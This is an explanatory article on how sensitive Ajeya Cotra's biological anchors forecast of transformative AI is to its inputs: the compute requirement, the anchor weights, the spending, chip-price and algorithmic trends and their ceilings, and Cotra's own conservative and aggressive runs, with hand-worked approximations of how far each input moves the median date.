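# How sensitive biological anchors forecasts of transformative AI are to their inputs

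## What the biological anchors model calculates and the values it starts from

The biological anchors model forecasts when a very powerful kind of artificial intelligence might become possible to build. It comes from Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), a four-part draft report written at Open Philanthropy, a US grant-making foundation, and released with a program and spreadsheets in which readers can enter their own numbers. The model estimates how much computation it would take to train such an AI, using the human brain, its development and its evolution as guides. It then estimates the year in which an AI project could afford that much computation. Cotra's median forecast was about 2050. People who accept the model's structure but prefer other numbers have used it to get dates decades apart.

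Cotra's report defines transformative AI (TAI) as AI whose wide use would speed up world economic growth about tenfold, from roughly 3% a year to roughly 30%. Cotra describes two ways a single trained model could do this. It could take over a large share of existing jobs, or speed up research so much that some further technology raises the growth rate a few years later.

Training tunes a neural network's adjustable numbers, its parameters, on a large set of examples. The biological anchors model measures training by the total FLOP it uses, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on a computer. The quantities are so large that forecasters count in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten; three OOMs are a factor of 1,000. Training AlphaStar, a program that plays StarCraft, took about 10²³ FLOP, and Cotra treats it as the largest training run of 2019. Her estimates for TAI range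 from about 10²⁸ to about 10⁴¹ FLOP.

### The compute requirement

The first half of the model produces the compute requirement, a probability distribution over the FLOP needed to train TAI with the methods of 2020. The restriction to 2020 methods matters because later improvements in algorithms enter in the second half. Four of Cotra's six biological comparisons share one formula:

Training FLOP = F × H × (K × P^α)

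F is the FLOP the model performs per "subjective second", the time the model takes to process as much data as a human does in one second. For a language model, that is about three or four words, according to the research group Epoch AI's 2022 summary of the report. H is the horizon length in subjective seconds. The bracket gives the number of training examples, which grows with the number of parameters P. K and α come from measurements on existing networks. With α near 0.8, a network ten times larger needs about six times as many examples.

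Cotra works through the small example of a model that learns an unfamiliar video game as fast as a person does. She assumes a horizon of one hour (3,600 seconds) and a network somewhat smaller than a mouse brain that uses 10¹¹ FLOP per subjective second and has about 3 billion parameters. With K at 1,700, the bracket comes to about 65 billion examples and the whole product to about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That much computation would cost around $200 million at 2020 prices, which she thinks explains why nobody had yet trained such a model.

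For TAI itself, Cotra bases F on the brain. Her central estimate is that a human brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and she supposes that a 2020-style network would need ten times as much to do the same work. The algorithmic efficiency multiplier is this ratio of the computation a 2020 machine-learning model needs to the computation a human brain uses for the same work. For ordinary neural networks, it enters the formula twice, because the ratio of computation to parameters is fairly stable across existing designs. Cotra therefore sets P about 1.5 OOMs below F, at some 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, a little under the number of synapses in the brain. A larger multiplier means both a larger network and more examples to train it on, so one extra OOM in the multiplier adds about two OOMs to the training computation.

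Horizon length is how much thinking time the model needs to get one useful training example. It can differ from the length of the task. A game of Dota takes about 20 minutes, but OpenAI's bot learned to play well with a horizon of about two minutes, largely because its skill at fast combat made up for mediocre strategy. Cotra calls horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty and considers every value from one second to several years plausible.

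Cotra bases her case for long horizons on evolution. TAI would probably have to learn new skills about as efficiently as a person can. Natural selection tuned that ability over generations lasting months or years, and it may take a similar amount of experience to tell which of two models learns better. Shorter horizons might be enough, though, because human feedback can stand in for distant outcomes, people can break long tasks into short steps, and skills learned on short problems may carry over to long ones. Cotra also tried a toy calculation in which a fixed fraction of the training examples goes to the shortest behaviours, the same fraction of the remainder to the next shortest, and so on up to a horizon of 32 years. A fraction of 0.2 gives an overall horizon of 4.4 years, while 0.8 gives 15 minutes. The evidence available in 2020 could not show which was closer to the truth.

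### The six anchors and their weights

An anchor is one of the six biological comparisons, and its weight is the probability Cotra assigns to its being the right one. The lifetime anchor, which requires the least computation, has a weight of 5%. It multiplies the computation a brain performs between birth and age 32, about 10²⁴ FLOP, by 1,000 to allow for the lower efficiency of machine learning.

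Three neural network anchors use the formula above with a brain-sized network and differ only in horizon length. The short-horizon anchor covers one second to about 17 minutes and has a median of about 10³¹ FLOP and a weight of 20%. The medium-horizon anchor covers about 17 minutes to about 12 days and has a median of about 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP and a weight of 30%, the largest of the six anchors. The long-horizon anchor covers about 12 days to 32 years and has a median of about 10³⁸ FLOP and a weight of 15%. These figures follow Cotra's own text; Epoch AI's summary swaps the short and long weights.

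The genome anchor, weighted at 10%, keeps the brain-sized F and a horizon of one to 32 years but sets the parameter count to the number of bytes in the human genome, about 750 million. This lowers its median to about 3 × 10³³ FLOP. Because the parameter count does not depend on F, the efficiency multiplier applies only once. The evolution anchor, also weighted at 10%, adds up the computation of all animal nervous systems since the first neurons. Cotra multiplies about 10²¹ animals alive at any time by a nematode worm's 10,000 FLOP per second and by 10¹⁶ seconds of history to get 10⁴¹ FLOP.

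These weights sum to 90%. The remaining 10% covers the possibility that all six comparisons are too low, in which case Cotra assumes TAI does not arrive this century. She thought 25% would also be defensible, but could not see how anyone would defend 50%.

Cotra also reduces the probability of low compute requirements, reasoning that if a training run on AlphaStar's scale were enough for TAI, some company would already have profited from it. She rules out everything below 10²³ FLOP and discounts values between 10²³ and 10²⁷, with smaller discounts for higher values. This removes about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability, which moves its median from 10²⁷ to 10²⁸ FLOP, and about 10% of the short-horizon anchor's. It has little effect on the other four anchors.

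Ranked from least to most training compute, the first three anchors (lifetime, short-horizon and genome) hold 35% of the total probability. The medium-horizon anchor comes next and brings the total to 65%, so the median of the distribution lies within the medium-horizon anchor.

### What a project could afford

The second half of the model forecasts how much computation will be available, based on three trends. The first is the price of chips, which determines how many FLOP a dollar buys. The second is spending on the largest single training run. The third is algorithmic progress, the rate at which better methods reduce the FLOP needed for a fixed result. Multiplying the FLOP bought by the gain from better algorithms since 2020 gives effective compute, which is directly comparable to the 2020 compute requirement.

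Rose Hadshar's 2023 paper *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, which compares Cotra's inputs with those of a forecasting tournament, quotes Cotra's reasoning for the spending forecast. Cotra expected a billion-dollar training run by 2025. She guessed that by 2040 a large technology company could raise hundreds of billions of dollars for a project to train TAI and spend about $100 billion of it on the final run, which implies that spending doubles about every two years. After 2040, growth slows as spending nears a ceiling, the most anyone would spend on one run. Cotra set this ceiling at 1% of the largest economy's GDP, with the Manhattan Project (about 1.7% of a year's GDP, spread over five years) and the Apollo programme (about 3.6%, over its four peak years) in mind. The spreadsheet uses a single doubling time for the whole path, and Cotra confirmed to Hadshar that 2.5 years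 from 2025 onwards is a fair reading of it.

Cotra assumed slower algorithmic progress for anchors with lower compute requirements, reasoning that if TAI already takes little compute to train, there is less room to reduce that compute further. She took the rates from studies of narrow benchmarks, lowered them using her own judgment, and spent less time on them than on any other major component of the model.

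| Input | Default value | Source and date |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar in 2025 | 4 × 10¹⁷ | Cotra's 2020 value, from the workings of Hadshar's comparison |
| Chip price halving time | 2.5 years, levelling off after about 6 OOMs | 2020 value, from Hadshar; levelling off from Epoch AI |
| Largest training run in 2025 | $1 billion, in 2020 dollars | 2020 value, from Hadshar |
| Doubling time of spending from 2025 | About 2.5 years on average | 2020 value, from Hadshar, confirmed by Cotra |
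| Spending ceiling | 1% of the largest economy's GDP, which grows 3% a year | 2020 value, from Hadshar |
| Halving time of the compute requirement | 2 to 3.5 years, depending on the anchor | 2020 value, from Hadshar |

In 2022 Cotra revised her price estimate (the first row). Hadshar's comparison lists the revised figure, 3.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar, alongside a spending forecast and halving times from 2020. Using such a list as "Cotra's inputs" starts the model almost one OOM ahead of where she started it. Cotra did not consider the 2020 inputs final either, and described her estimates as "very much in flux" in *Draft report on AI timelines*, the post that announced the report.

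### The default forecast

For each year, the model works out the effective compute that the largest project could buy, finds the share of each anchor's distribution that lies below that amount, and adds up the shares by weight. In symbols, the probability that TAI is affordable in year t is

P(t) = w₁S₁(t) + w₂S₂(t) + … + w₆S₆(t)

where w is an anchor's weight and S(t) the share of its distribution within reach that year. The median date is the year in which P(t) passes 50%.

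A rough calculation for 2050 shows why the default median falls where it does. In 2025, $1 billion buys 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Over the next 25 years the price of computation halves ten times, so each dollar buys about 1,000 times as much. Spending would also double ten times, but it is capped at 1% of US GDP. With 3% annual growth from about $21 trillion in 2020, that cap is about $500 billion in 2050, or 500 times the 2025 spending. The largest project could then buy about 2 × 10³² FLOP. If algorithmic progress halves the compute requirement every three years, it adds another factor of about 300, which brings effective compute to between 6 and 7 × 10³⁴ FLOP. The medium-horizon median is 3 × 10³⁴, so by 2050 the largest project can pay for a little over half of the medium-horizon anchor's range and most of what lies below it.

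According to Hadshar, the full model with Cotra's best-guess inputs gives a probability of about 8% by 2030, 46% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. Epoch AI gives 47% for 2050, and puts the 10% point at 2031, the median at 2052 and the 90% point beyond 2100. Cotra rounded the median to 2050 to avoid suggesting more precision than the estimates had. She also published a conservative and an aggressive set of inputs.

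All of these are dates at which someone could afford the training run, not dates at which TAI would exist or would have changed the growth rate of the world economy. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, points out in his 2021 lay summary, *Forecasting transformative AI*, that a project also needs researchers, experiments and some way to give the model an enormous number of tries at the right task, and that this last requirement may prove prohibitively hard. TAI could also arrive sooner than these dates if a cheaper route appeared that nobody had costed, such as joining several specialised systems together, or if AI that falls short of TAI earned enough money to bring the training run forward. According to the report, as Karnofsky relays it, the forecast is probably too early for the next few years and too late for dates more than 50 years out.

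## How far each input can move the median, from the model's arithmetic

*Transformative AI and Compute* (2021), a series of posts on hardware's role in AI forecasts, points out that the three factors that make up effective compute in Cotra's model (spending, FLOP per dollar and the gain from better algorithms) all follow logistic curves. A logistic curve grows at a steady percentage rate for a long time, then flattens as it nears a ceiling. While the ceilings are far off, simple algebra approximates the model and gives a rough idea of how many years each input can move the median. The estimates below are illustrations worked out by hand, not runs of Cotra's spreadsheet, and can be off by a few years.

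### The date-shift formula

Logarithms turn the product of the three factors into a sum. If E(t) is the effective compute of year t in OOMs, then

E(t) = log₁₀(dollars) + log₁₀(FLOP per dollar) + log₁₀(algorithmic gain)

and the growth rate of E, written g, is the sum of the three separate growth rates. A quantity that doubles every T years grows by 0.301/T OOM a year, since 0.301 is the logarithm of 2. By default, spending and FLOP per dollar both double about every 2.5 years, and 2.5 years is also a fair middle value for the anchors' halving times. Each trend then contributes 0.12 OOM a year and g comes to 0.36, so effective compute grows about 2.3-fold a year.

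*What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* (2023), which presents a more detailed successor to the model, draws it as lines on a chart: training runs rise, the requirement falls, and TAI becomes possible where they cross. Counting algorithmic progress on the rising side leaves one rising line and a fixed target. The target is M, the number of OOMs below which half of the total probability lies. If G is the gap between M and E(2025), then

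median date = 2025 + G/g

A change of ΔM in the requirement therefore moves the median date by ΔM/g years, or about 2.8 years per OOM at the default growth rate. A one-OOM change in a starting value moves the median by the same amount. If the largest run of 2025 cost $100 million instead of $1 billion, or if a dollar bought a tenth as many FLOP that year, the median would come 2.8 years later.

Growth rates work differently, because they divide the whole gap. The default gap is between 8 and 9 OOMs. At 0.36 OOM a year, a 9-OOM gap takes 25 years to close, which gives 2050. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), a blogger's retrospective on the forecast, puts the recent rate of algorithmic progress at threefold a year. At that rate, algorithmic progress alone adds 0.48 OOM a year, g doubles to 0.72, and the gap closes in 12.5 years, in 2037. Each OOM in the gap then accounts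 for only 1.4 years. This result needs 6 OOMs of algorithmic progress, which is more than the model's default ceilings allow (discussed below).

Astral Codex Ten also reports that Cotra expected growth of 3.6-fold a year, or 0.56 orders of magnitude (OOM). At that rate a 9-OOM gap would close by 2041, so the average growth behind a median of about 2050 must be slower.

The next table varies the gap and the growth rate together, with each growth rate constant over time and no ceilings. In the slow column, every doubling time is 4.5 years instead of 2.5.

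| Gap in 2025 | Slow: 0.20 OOM a year | Default: 0.36 OOM a year | Fast algorithms: 0.72 OOM a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 OOMs | 2055 | 2042 | 2033 |
| 9 OOMs | 2070 | 2050 | 2037 |
| 12 OOMs | 2085 | 2058 | 2042 |

Two people who disagree by 6 OOMs about the compute requirement have medians 30 years apart in the slow column, 17 years apart at the default rate and 8 years apart in the fast column. Faster growth therefore makes every argument about brains, horizons and anchor weights matter less. The growth rate in turn matters less when the compute requirement is low. Hadshar adds a similar caveat to her comparison, that even the slow price and spending trends her tournament forecasters expected are compatible with very short timelines if the training requirement is low enough.

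Shortening a doubling time also moves the median more than lengthening it by the same amount, because g depends on the reciprocals of the doubling times. Lengthening one of the three from 2.5 to 3.5 years delays the 2050 median by less than three years, while shortening it to 1.5 years brings the median forward by four to five years. If one trend stopped in 2025, the median would move to about 2062.

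### Inputs inside the compute requirement

Some inputs affect the compute requirement more than others. The table below shows, for each anchor, how many OOMs the training compute requirement rises when a given input rises by one OOM.

| Input raised by one OOM | Neural network anchors | Genome anchor | Lifetime anchor | Evolution anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon length | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Brain FLOP per second | 1.8 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
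| Efficiency multiplier | 1.8 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| FLOP per parameter | −0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Horizon length multiplies everything else in the formula, so a horizon ten times as long requires ten times as much training computation. The centres of the three horizon bands (about half a minute, nearly nine hours and one year) are 3 OOMs apart, and each step moves the median by about eight years at the default growth rate. Cotra's full plausible range, from one second to 32 years, spans 9 OOMs, which moves the median by 25 years. No other input to the requirement has as wide a range, and she reports that differing intuitions about horizon length seemed to drive much of the disagreement about timelines among the people she talked to.

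Much of that disagreement concerns training that mixes short and long horizons. On one view that Cotra describes, some fixed fraction of the training data has to cover long-horizon behaviour, especially learning complicated new things over months. The effective horizon is at least that fraction times the long horizon. If 10% of the examples must last a year, the effective horizon is about five weeks. Lowering the fraction to 1% cuts the horizon to under four days and moves the median 2.8 years earlier. Her toy calculation with exponentially decaying fractions is far more sensitive. Its two results, 4.4 years and 15 minutes, are about 5 orders of magnitude apart, which moves the median by 14 years.

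Cotra also thought that tricks for shortening horizons, such as human feedback and breaking tasks into steps, would take years of accumulated know-how and were more likely to work in 2030 or 2040 than in 2020. She wrote that a more accurate model would raise the probability of short horizons over time, but she did not build this into hers. Shortening horizons would act as a fourth growth rate in the formula. If researchers shortened the necessary horizon by one OOM per decade, g would rise from 0.36 to 0.46 and the median would move from 2050 to about 2044.

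The efficiency multiplier enters the neural network anchors twice, the second time through P^0.8. Raising the multiplier by one OOM therefore adds 1 + 0.8 = 1.8 OOMs of training compute, which Cotra rounds to 2. That is five years at the default growth rate and two and a half at the faster one. The evolution and genome anchors use the multiplier once, and the lifetime anchor does not use it.

An error in the estimate of the brain's computation is counted twice in the same way. *Biological Anchors* (2022), Astral Codex Ten's review of the report, cites a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second from Open Philanthropy's Joe Carlsmith. Moving from the central 10¹⁵ to either end of the range shifts the neural network anchors by 3.6 OOMs, or about ten years. The model's overall median would shift somewhat less, because the evolution anchor starts from nematodes and does not depend on the human brain.

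The ratio of computation to parameters is a less conspicuous input. Cotra starts from existing designs, which perform between 1 and 100 FLOP per parameter each time the network runs. She then estimates that a transformative model would have to run 0.1 to 10 times a second, based on the firing rate of synapses, the speed at which people read and speak, and human reaction times. Multiplying the two ranges gives 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second, and she settles on about 30 because researchers have a reason to keep parameter counts low. Each OOM in this ratio changes the training requirement by 0.8 OOM, which moves the median by a little over two years. Going from the middle of the range to either end moves it by four to five years.

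Raising the exponent α from 0.8 to 0.9 delays the median by about one year if the curve still fits the measurements on existing networks. With 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters and K held fixed, the same change would add 1.4 OOMs of training, or four years. But K and α describe the same measurements, so a steeper curve that still passes through them needs a smaller K. The largest existing network had about 10¹¹ parameters when Cotra wrote, so the two curves differ only over the 3.5 OOMs of extrapolation beyond the data, which adds about 0.35 OOM of training.

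### How anchor weights move the median

Changing an anchor's weight shifts the median of a mixture, and a short derivation gives the size of the shift. Let Fᵢ(x) be the share of anchor i's distribution that lies below x OOMs. The whole mixture is F(x) = Σ wᵢFᵢ(x), and M is the point where F(M) = 0.5. Now move a small weight e from anchor j to anchor i. At the old median, F rises by e × (Fᵢ(M) − Fⱼ(M)). The new median has to lie lower by enough to cancel this rise, and each OOM of movement cancels f(M), the probability per OOM near the median. So

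ΔM ≈ −e × (Fᵢ(M) − Fⱼ(M)) / f(M)

f can be estimated from the published default forecast. The probability rises from 8% in 2030 to 46% in 2050, while effective compute grows by about 7 OOMs at the default rate. That averages a little over 5 percentage points per OOM, and the density near the middle should be slightly higher, say 6 points. The density is low because the distribution is so wide, spanning more than 20 OOMs according to *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* (2022).

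The most drastic swap available moves all 10 points of the evolution anchor's weight to the lifetime anchor. This removes the anchor that requires the most compute and triples the weight of the one that requires the least, but it shifts the median only modestly. If the lifetime distribution lay entirely below the median and the evolution distribution entirely above it, the shift would reach its upper limit of 0.10/0.06, or about 1.7 OOMs, which is roughly five years at the default rate. Both distributions have long tails that reach towards the middle, so the actual shift would be smaller. If 85% of the lifetime distribution and 15% of the evolution distribution lay below the median, for example, the shift would be 1.2 OOMs, or a little over three years.

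Shifts of weight toward earlier and later anchors can offset each other in the median. Suppose we move 10 percentage points of weight from the medium-horizon anchor, five to the lifetime anchor and five to the evolution anchor. With the same illustrative shares, the lifetime anchor's extra weight raises F at the median by 0.05 × 0.35 and the evolution anchor's lowers it by the same amount, so the median doesn't change. However, very early and very late dates both become more likely.

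Astral Codex Ten reports that dropping every anchor except a human-sized brain with a horizon of hours to days leaves the model's estimates almost unchanged. The formula supports this. With all 90 points on the medium-horizon anchor, the median falls at that anchor's 56th percentile, just above its midpoint of 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP. The retrospective also argues that differences between horizon lengths matter little compared with the twelve OOMs the model has to cross. That goes too far for the default growth rate, at which putting all the weight on the short-horizon anchor would lower the median requirement by about 3.5 OOMs and bring the date forward by almost ten years. At the faster growth rate, it would bring the date forward by five years, which is still more than most other changes to the weights can produce.

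If anchor k's distribution slides by d OOMs, the median moves by d times that anchor's share of the density at the median, wₖfₖ(M)/f(M). An anchor with little probability near the median can therefore move a long way with little effect. Cotra suspected that researchers could improve on natural selection, for instance by using smaller populations or clearer tests of fitness, and considered sliding the evolution distribution to the left. She left it centred on 10⁴¹ FLOP, partly because she might have missed some of evolution's computation. The choice made little difference to the median. If the evolution anchor has 3% of its probability in the OOM around the median, its share of the density there is 5%, and sliding it by 3 OOMs moves the median date by about five months.

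For the same reason, the discount on low compute requirements hardly changes the median. It moves the lifetime anchor's midpoint by a full OOM, but that midpoint stays far below the median. The discount does matter for the probability of TAI in the next few years, most of which comes from the lifetime anchor.

Cotra reserves 10% of her probability for the case that all six anchors are too low. This affects the median more than its size suggests, because all of it always lies above the median. Spreading that 10% over the six anchors in proportion to their weights would lower the median by about 0.8 OOM, or a little over two years. Raising it to 25%, which she thought defensible, would raise the median by about 1.7 OOMs, or nearly five years.

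### When the ceilings start to matter

Everything so far assumes steady growth, but each of the three trends has a ceiling, and whether that ceiling affects the median depends on when the trend reaches it. Spending that starts at $1 billion in 2025 and doubles every two years reaches its ceiling of 1% of GDP, about $400 billion, in 2042. With a doubling time of 2.5 years, it does so in 2047. After that, spending can grow only as fast as GDP, 0.013 OOM a year, so g drops from 0.36 to 0.25 and each remaining OOM takes almost four years.

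In the 9-OOM example, the spending ceiling moves the median by about a year, from 2050 to 2051, so raising it to 10% of GDP would bring the median forward by a year at most. Cutting it to 0.1% has a larger effect, because spending would reach the ceiling in 2038 and the median would move to 2055. If algorithms improve threefold a year and the median falls in 2037, even the 0.1% ceiling has no effect. The logistic shape of the spending curve adds a small delay. When a steady exponential would reach the ceiling, a logistic curve has reached only half of it, and this 0.3 OOM shortfall delays the median by roughly another year. Assumed GDP growth matters less. At 2% instead of 3%, the 2050 ceiling would be about a quarter lower, which delays the median by half a year.

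Chip prices would reach their limit last. At 0.12 OOM a year, 6 OOMs of improvement would take until about 2075, so the limit doesn't affect a median near 2050.

Caps on algorithmic progress are reached earlier and matter more. The dates in the table count from 2025, and the last column applies the threefold yearly rate to the same caps.

| Anchor | Default halving time | Largest total gain | Cap reached at default rate | Cap reached at 3× a year |
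|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 3.5 years | 2 OOMs | 2048 | 2029 |
| Short-horizon | 3 years | 2 OOMs | 2045 | 2029 |
| Genome | 3 years | 3 OOMs | 2055 | 2031 |
| Medium-horizon | 2 years | 3 OOMs | 2045 | 2031 |
| Long-horizon | 2 years | 4 OOMs | 2052 | 2033 |
| Evolution | 2 years | 5 OOMs | 2058 | 2035 |

The median falls within the medium-horizon anchor, which caps algorithmic progress at 3 OOMs. With the faster algorithmic rate in the 9-OOM example and this cap unchanged, algorithmic progress reaches 3 OOMs by 2031 and then stops. Spending and chip prices have to supply the other 6 OOMs at 0.24 a year, which takes 25 years, so the median stays at 2050. A cap of 5 OOMs moves it to about 2042, and it reaches 2037 only with a cap of 6 or more. Entering a faster algorithmic rate in the spreadsheet therefore hardly changes the median unless the user raises the cap in the same run.

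The spending trend behaves the same way. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, a related forecasting tool, gives a range of 25.9% to 151.3% for annual growth in investment in large training runs between 2015 and 2022. Without a ceiling on spending, the top of that range would put the 9-OOM median in 2039 and the bottom would put it in 2051. With a ceiling of 1% of GDP, both ends give about 2051, because even the slow path has almost reached the ceiling by then. Around the model's default settings, slower spending therefore delays the median by years, while faster spending mostly brings forward the early part of the distribution.

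After 2050 the ceilings limit growth. Multiplying the largest possible values for 2100 (10²⁴ FLOP per dollar, about $2.2 trillion of spending and a 5-OOM algorithmic gain) gives 2 × 10⁴¹ FLOP, only twice the evolution anchor's central estimate. This explains why the evolution anchor's probability reaches 50% around 2090 and stays there through 2100, as *Examining evolution as an upper bound for AGI timelines* describes. The post attributes the flattening to the model's maximum and minimum assumptions. The date-shift formula, which assumes constant growth, would have put that anchor's 50% point at about 2065.

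### Ways of testing sensitivity

Nearly all the shifts above come from one-at-a-time tests, which change a single input and hold the rest fixed. These tests are easy to follow and show what each input does, but they miss effects that depend on two inputs together. Changing the algorithmic rate has almost no effect if the cap stays at 3 OOMs, and changing the cap has little effect at the default rate, but changing both moves the median by more than a decade. The test of α instead overstated the input's effect fourfold, because it held K fixed. An input's apparent importance also depends on how far it is moved. Brain FLOP per second looks decisive when varied across Carlsmith's whole range but minor when varied by a factor of two.

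A scenario run changes several inputs at once so that they fit a single view of the world. Cotra's conservative and aggressive settings are examples. Another is a run in Astral Codex Ten's review that changed the anchor weights, the spending ceiling, GDP growth, and the chip and algorithm rates, and moved the median only from 2052 to about 2065. In that run, slower chip progress and a lower ceiling pushed the date later while faster algorithms pushed it earlier, so the small net change may combine larger opposing effects that can't be separated using the final figure alone. Scenarios that push every input in the same direction can also be very unlikely. If five independent inputs each have a one-in-ten chance of being as extreme as the scenario assumes, the chance that all five are is one in 100,000.

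Simulation gives every input a probability distribution, draws thousands of combinations and collects the resulting dates, which captures interactions and ceilings automatically. Cotra's model uses distributions only for the compute requirement, which it derives from brain computation, horizon length, parameter count and the scaling exponent. It treats price, spending and algorithmic trends as single numbers. The published spread, from a 10% chance by 2031 to a 90% point beyond 2100, therefore reflects uncertainty about the requirement but not about those trends. Astral Codex Ten quotes Marius Hobbhahn of the safety organisation Apollo Research making this criticism, and suggests that a formal analysis with distributions might have shown algorithmic progress to be a crucial term.

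A rough calculation shows how much uncertainty the single values leave out. With a 9-OOM gap and 5.5 percentage points of probability per OOM, the probability that TAI is affordable by 2040 is about 17% at the slow growth rate from the earlier table, 30% at the default and 60% at the fast one. Someone who thought the three rates equally likely should say 36%, while a model with only the default rate gives 30% and no range.

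Simulation also has limits, because its result depends on the distributions chosen for the inputs and on whether the inputs are correlated. Cheaper chips and better algorithms would probably make AI more profitable and so raise spending. Sampling these three inputs independently would then understate the probability of both very early and very late dates.

None of these tests examines the model's structure. Cotra combines the anchors as a weighted mixture, which assumes that one of them is right and nobody knows which. Commenters on *Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors* (2022), a post about David Roodman's review of the report, discuss other rules. TAI would arrive at the latest of the anchors' dates if it has to meet every anchor's condition, and at the earliest if any one condition is enough. For two independent anchors that each give 50% by 2050, the probability by that year would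 be 25% if TAI has to meet both conditions and 75% if either is enough, compared with 50% under an equal mixture. Another option treats the anchors as noisy measurements of one quantity and averages them, giving more weight to narrower distributions. That would pull the median towards the genome anchor, whose distribution is narrower than those of the neural network anchors, and would shrink the 20-OOM spread that the exchange rates for anchor weights depend on.

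## The author's own sensitivity runs and her 2022 revision

Cotra's report includes a conservative and an aggressive view alongside her best guess. In a 2021 interview, she changed individual inputs in the spreadsheet, and in August 2022 she revised her median forecast.

### The conservative and aggressive forecasts

The table below gives figures from Part 4 of Cotra's report, "Timelines estimates and responses to objections", as quoted in *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI Timelines*, a 2022 critique that checked Karnofsky's forecasts against their sources.

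| | Conservative | Best guess | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of TAI by 2036 | 2% | 18% | 45% |
| Probability of TAI by 2100 | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| Median date | About 2090 | About 2050 | About 2040 |

The aggressive median is ten years earlier than the best guess and the conservative median is 40 years later, but the two views are about equally far from the best guess in probability. The best-guess curve gives roughly 26% in 2040 and 72% in 2090 (by straight-line interpolation between published points). Those years are the aggressive and conservative medians, so the aggressive view is about 24 points above the best guess in 2040 and the conservative view is about 22 points below it in 2090. The gaps in years differ so much because the best-guess curve rises about two points a year before 2050 and only about 0.6 a year afterwards, once the ceilings on spending and algorithmic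 progress start to slow it.

Each view has a spreadsheet with its own set of inputs. Hadshar's comparison includes one of the conservative inputs, a cost of $300 million instead of $1 billion for the largest training run of 2025. That difference is half an order of magnitude, which the date-shift formula converts to a year and a half. The other conservative inputs must account for the remaining 38 years or so.

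We can't tell from the medians alone where those years come from, because very different changes lead to the same date. With the default trends, the largest project of 2090 could buy roughly 10³⁹ FLOP of effective compute, so the median would move to 2090 if the median requirement rose by about four OOMs, to a little above the centre of the long-horizon anchor. It would also move to 2090 with the default requirement if effective compute grew only 0.14 OOM a year, not much faster than chip prices improve by themselves. A 2040 median follows from a requirement 3.6 OOMs lower, near the centre of the short-horizon anchor, or from growth of 0.6 OOM a year instead of 0.36. The gap between Cotra's two extremes can therefore be read as roughly the difference between long and short horizons if we accept her trends, or as a dispute about growth if we accept her view of horizons.

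The range from 2040 to 2090 is a range of medians, not a confidence interval. Cotra calls the two dates her "most aggressive plausible median" and "most conservative plausible median", and she says that anything from 2% to 45% might be defensible as the probability of transformative AI by 2036. These are judgments about which views a reasonable person could hold, and she attached no probability to the true median lying between the two dates. A commenter on the red-teaming critique made this point against averaging the two views, and suggested re-running the model with proper intervals on every input. Hadshar's labels are easy to confuse with Cotra's because they are nearly the same, but they refer to inputs taken from the 5th and 95th percentiles that tournament forecasters gave. The spread within Cotra's default forecast is wider than the range of medians because it also includes uncertainty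 about which compute requirement is right.

### Changing single inputs

In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP, Cotra opened the spreadsheet and changed inputs one at a time. The unrounded median was 2053. She read off these results:

| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| Largest run costs $100 billion now, not $1 billion | Chance within five years rises from 3% to 10% |
| Spending doubles every year, not every 2.5 years | Chance by 2036 rises from 20% to 25% |
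| No algorithmic progress at all | Chance by 2036 falls from about 20% to 12%, and by 2100 from about 80% to 60% |
| Chance that every anchor is too low stays at 10% | Chance by 2100 falls from about 80% to 70% |

The first change amounts to two orders of magnitude, but it affects the early years, where the distribution has little probability. By the 2040s it has almost no effect, because both spending paths end at the same 1% of GDP. With faster doubling, spending reaches that ceiling around 2035, compared with 2050 in the default run, so this change also mainly affects dates before the median. Cotra added that a ceiling of 10% of GDP would mostly raise the probabilities for the middle and later years.

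Of the four runs, the one that removes algorithmic progress moves the median most. It gives a probability of 12% by 2036 and only 60% by 2100, so its median probably falls in the 2070s or 2080s. That is later than the 2062 that the date-shift formula gives for one stopped trend, because the formula leaves out the ceilings. The test is extreme, since nobody expects algorithms to stop improving. It is more useful for showing how much the forecast depends on the trend than for estimating how far a plausible error would move it.

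The last row concerns the 10% chance that no anchor is high enough. Simple descriptions of the model leave out that this figure applies only to 2020. Cotra lowers it to 3% by 2100 and spreads the difference over the anchors in proportion to their weights, as a crude allowance for breakthroughs. Most of this reduction comes too late to affect the median much. Without it, the curve goes nearly flat after 2080, which she thought looked bizarre.

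While writing the report, Cotra found that the median stayed about the same when she gave all six anchors equal weight, and when she kept only the three neural network anchors with equal weights. These checks offer limited reassurance because both alternatives add weight on both sides of the middle, and the additions happen to balance. For illustration, suppose the share of each anchor's distribution below the default median requirement is 85% for the lifetime anchor, 90% for short horizons, 80% for the genome, 55% for medium horizons, and 15% each for long horizons and evolution. Cotra's weights then put 50.5% of the total below that point, equal weights put 51% there, and the three neural network anchors (at 30% each) put 48%. Neither check resembles the disagreement Cotra said she heard from critics, some of whom thought the lifetime anchor would work while others thought nothing smaller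 than evolution would. Each of those views puts weight on only one side. Equal weights also change the forecast for the early years a good deal, as Cotra conceded when Filan pressed her, because they triple the lifetime anchor's weight.

She also expected that somebody would already have built TAI if it were cheap, and she estimated that this assumption has a surprisingly large effect. She guessed that with much less faith in markets, and an expectation that AI's abilities arrive suddenly, her forecast would have been at least five years earlier and perhaps ten. Her discount on low compute requirements reflects the assumption and fades out at about $30 billion, but by itself it hardly moves the median. Her guess makes more sense if the same intuition also shaped her weights, and in the interview she gives it as one reason for marking down the lifetime anchor. Raising that anchor's weight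 from 5% to 25%, and shrinking the others in proportion, would bring the median forward by a little over three years on the illustrative shares above.

### The inputs she considered important and the ones she considered weak

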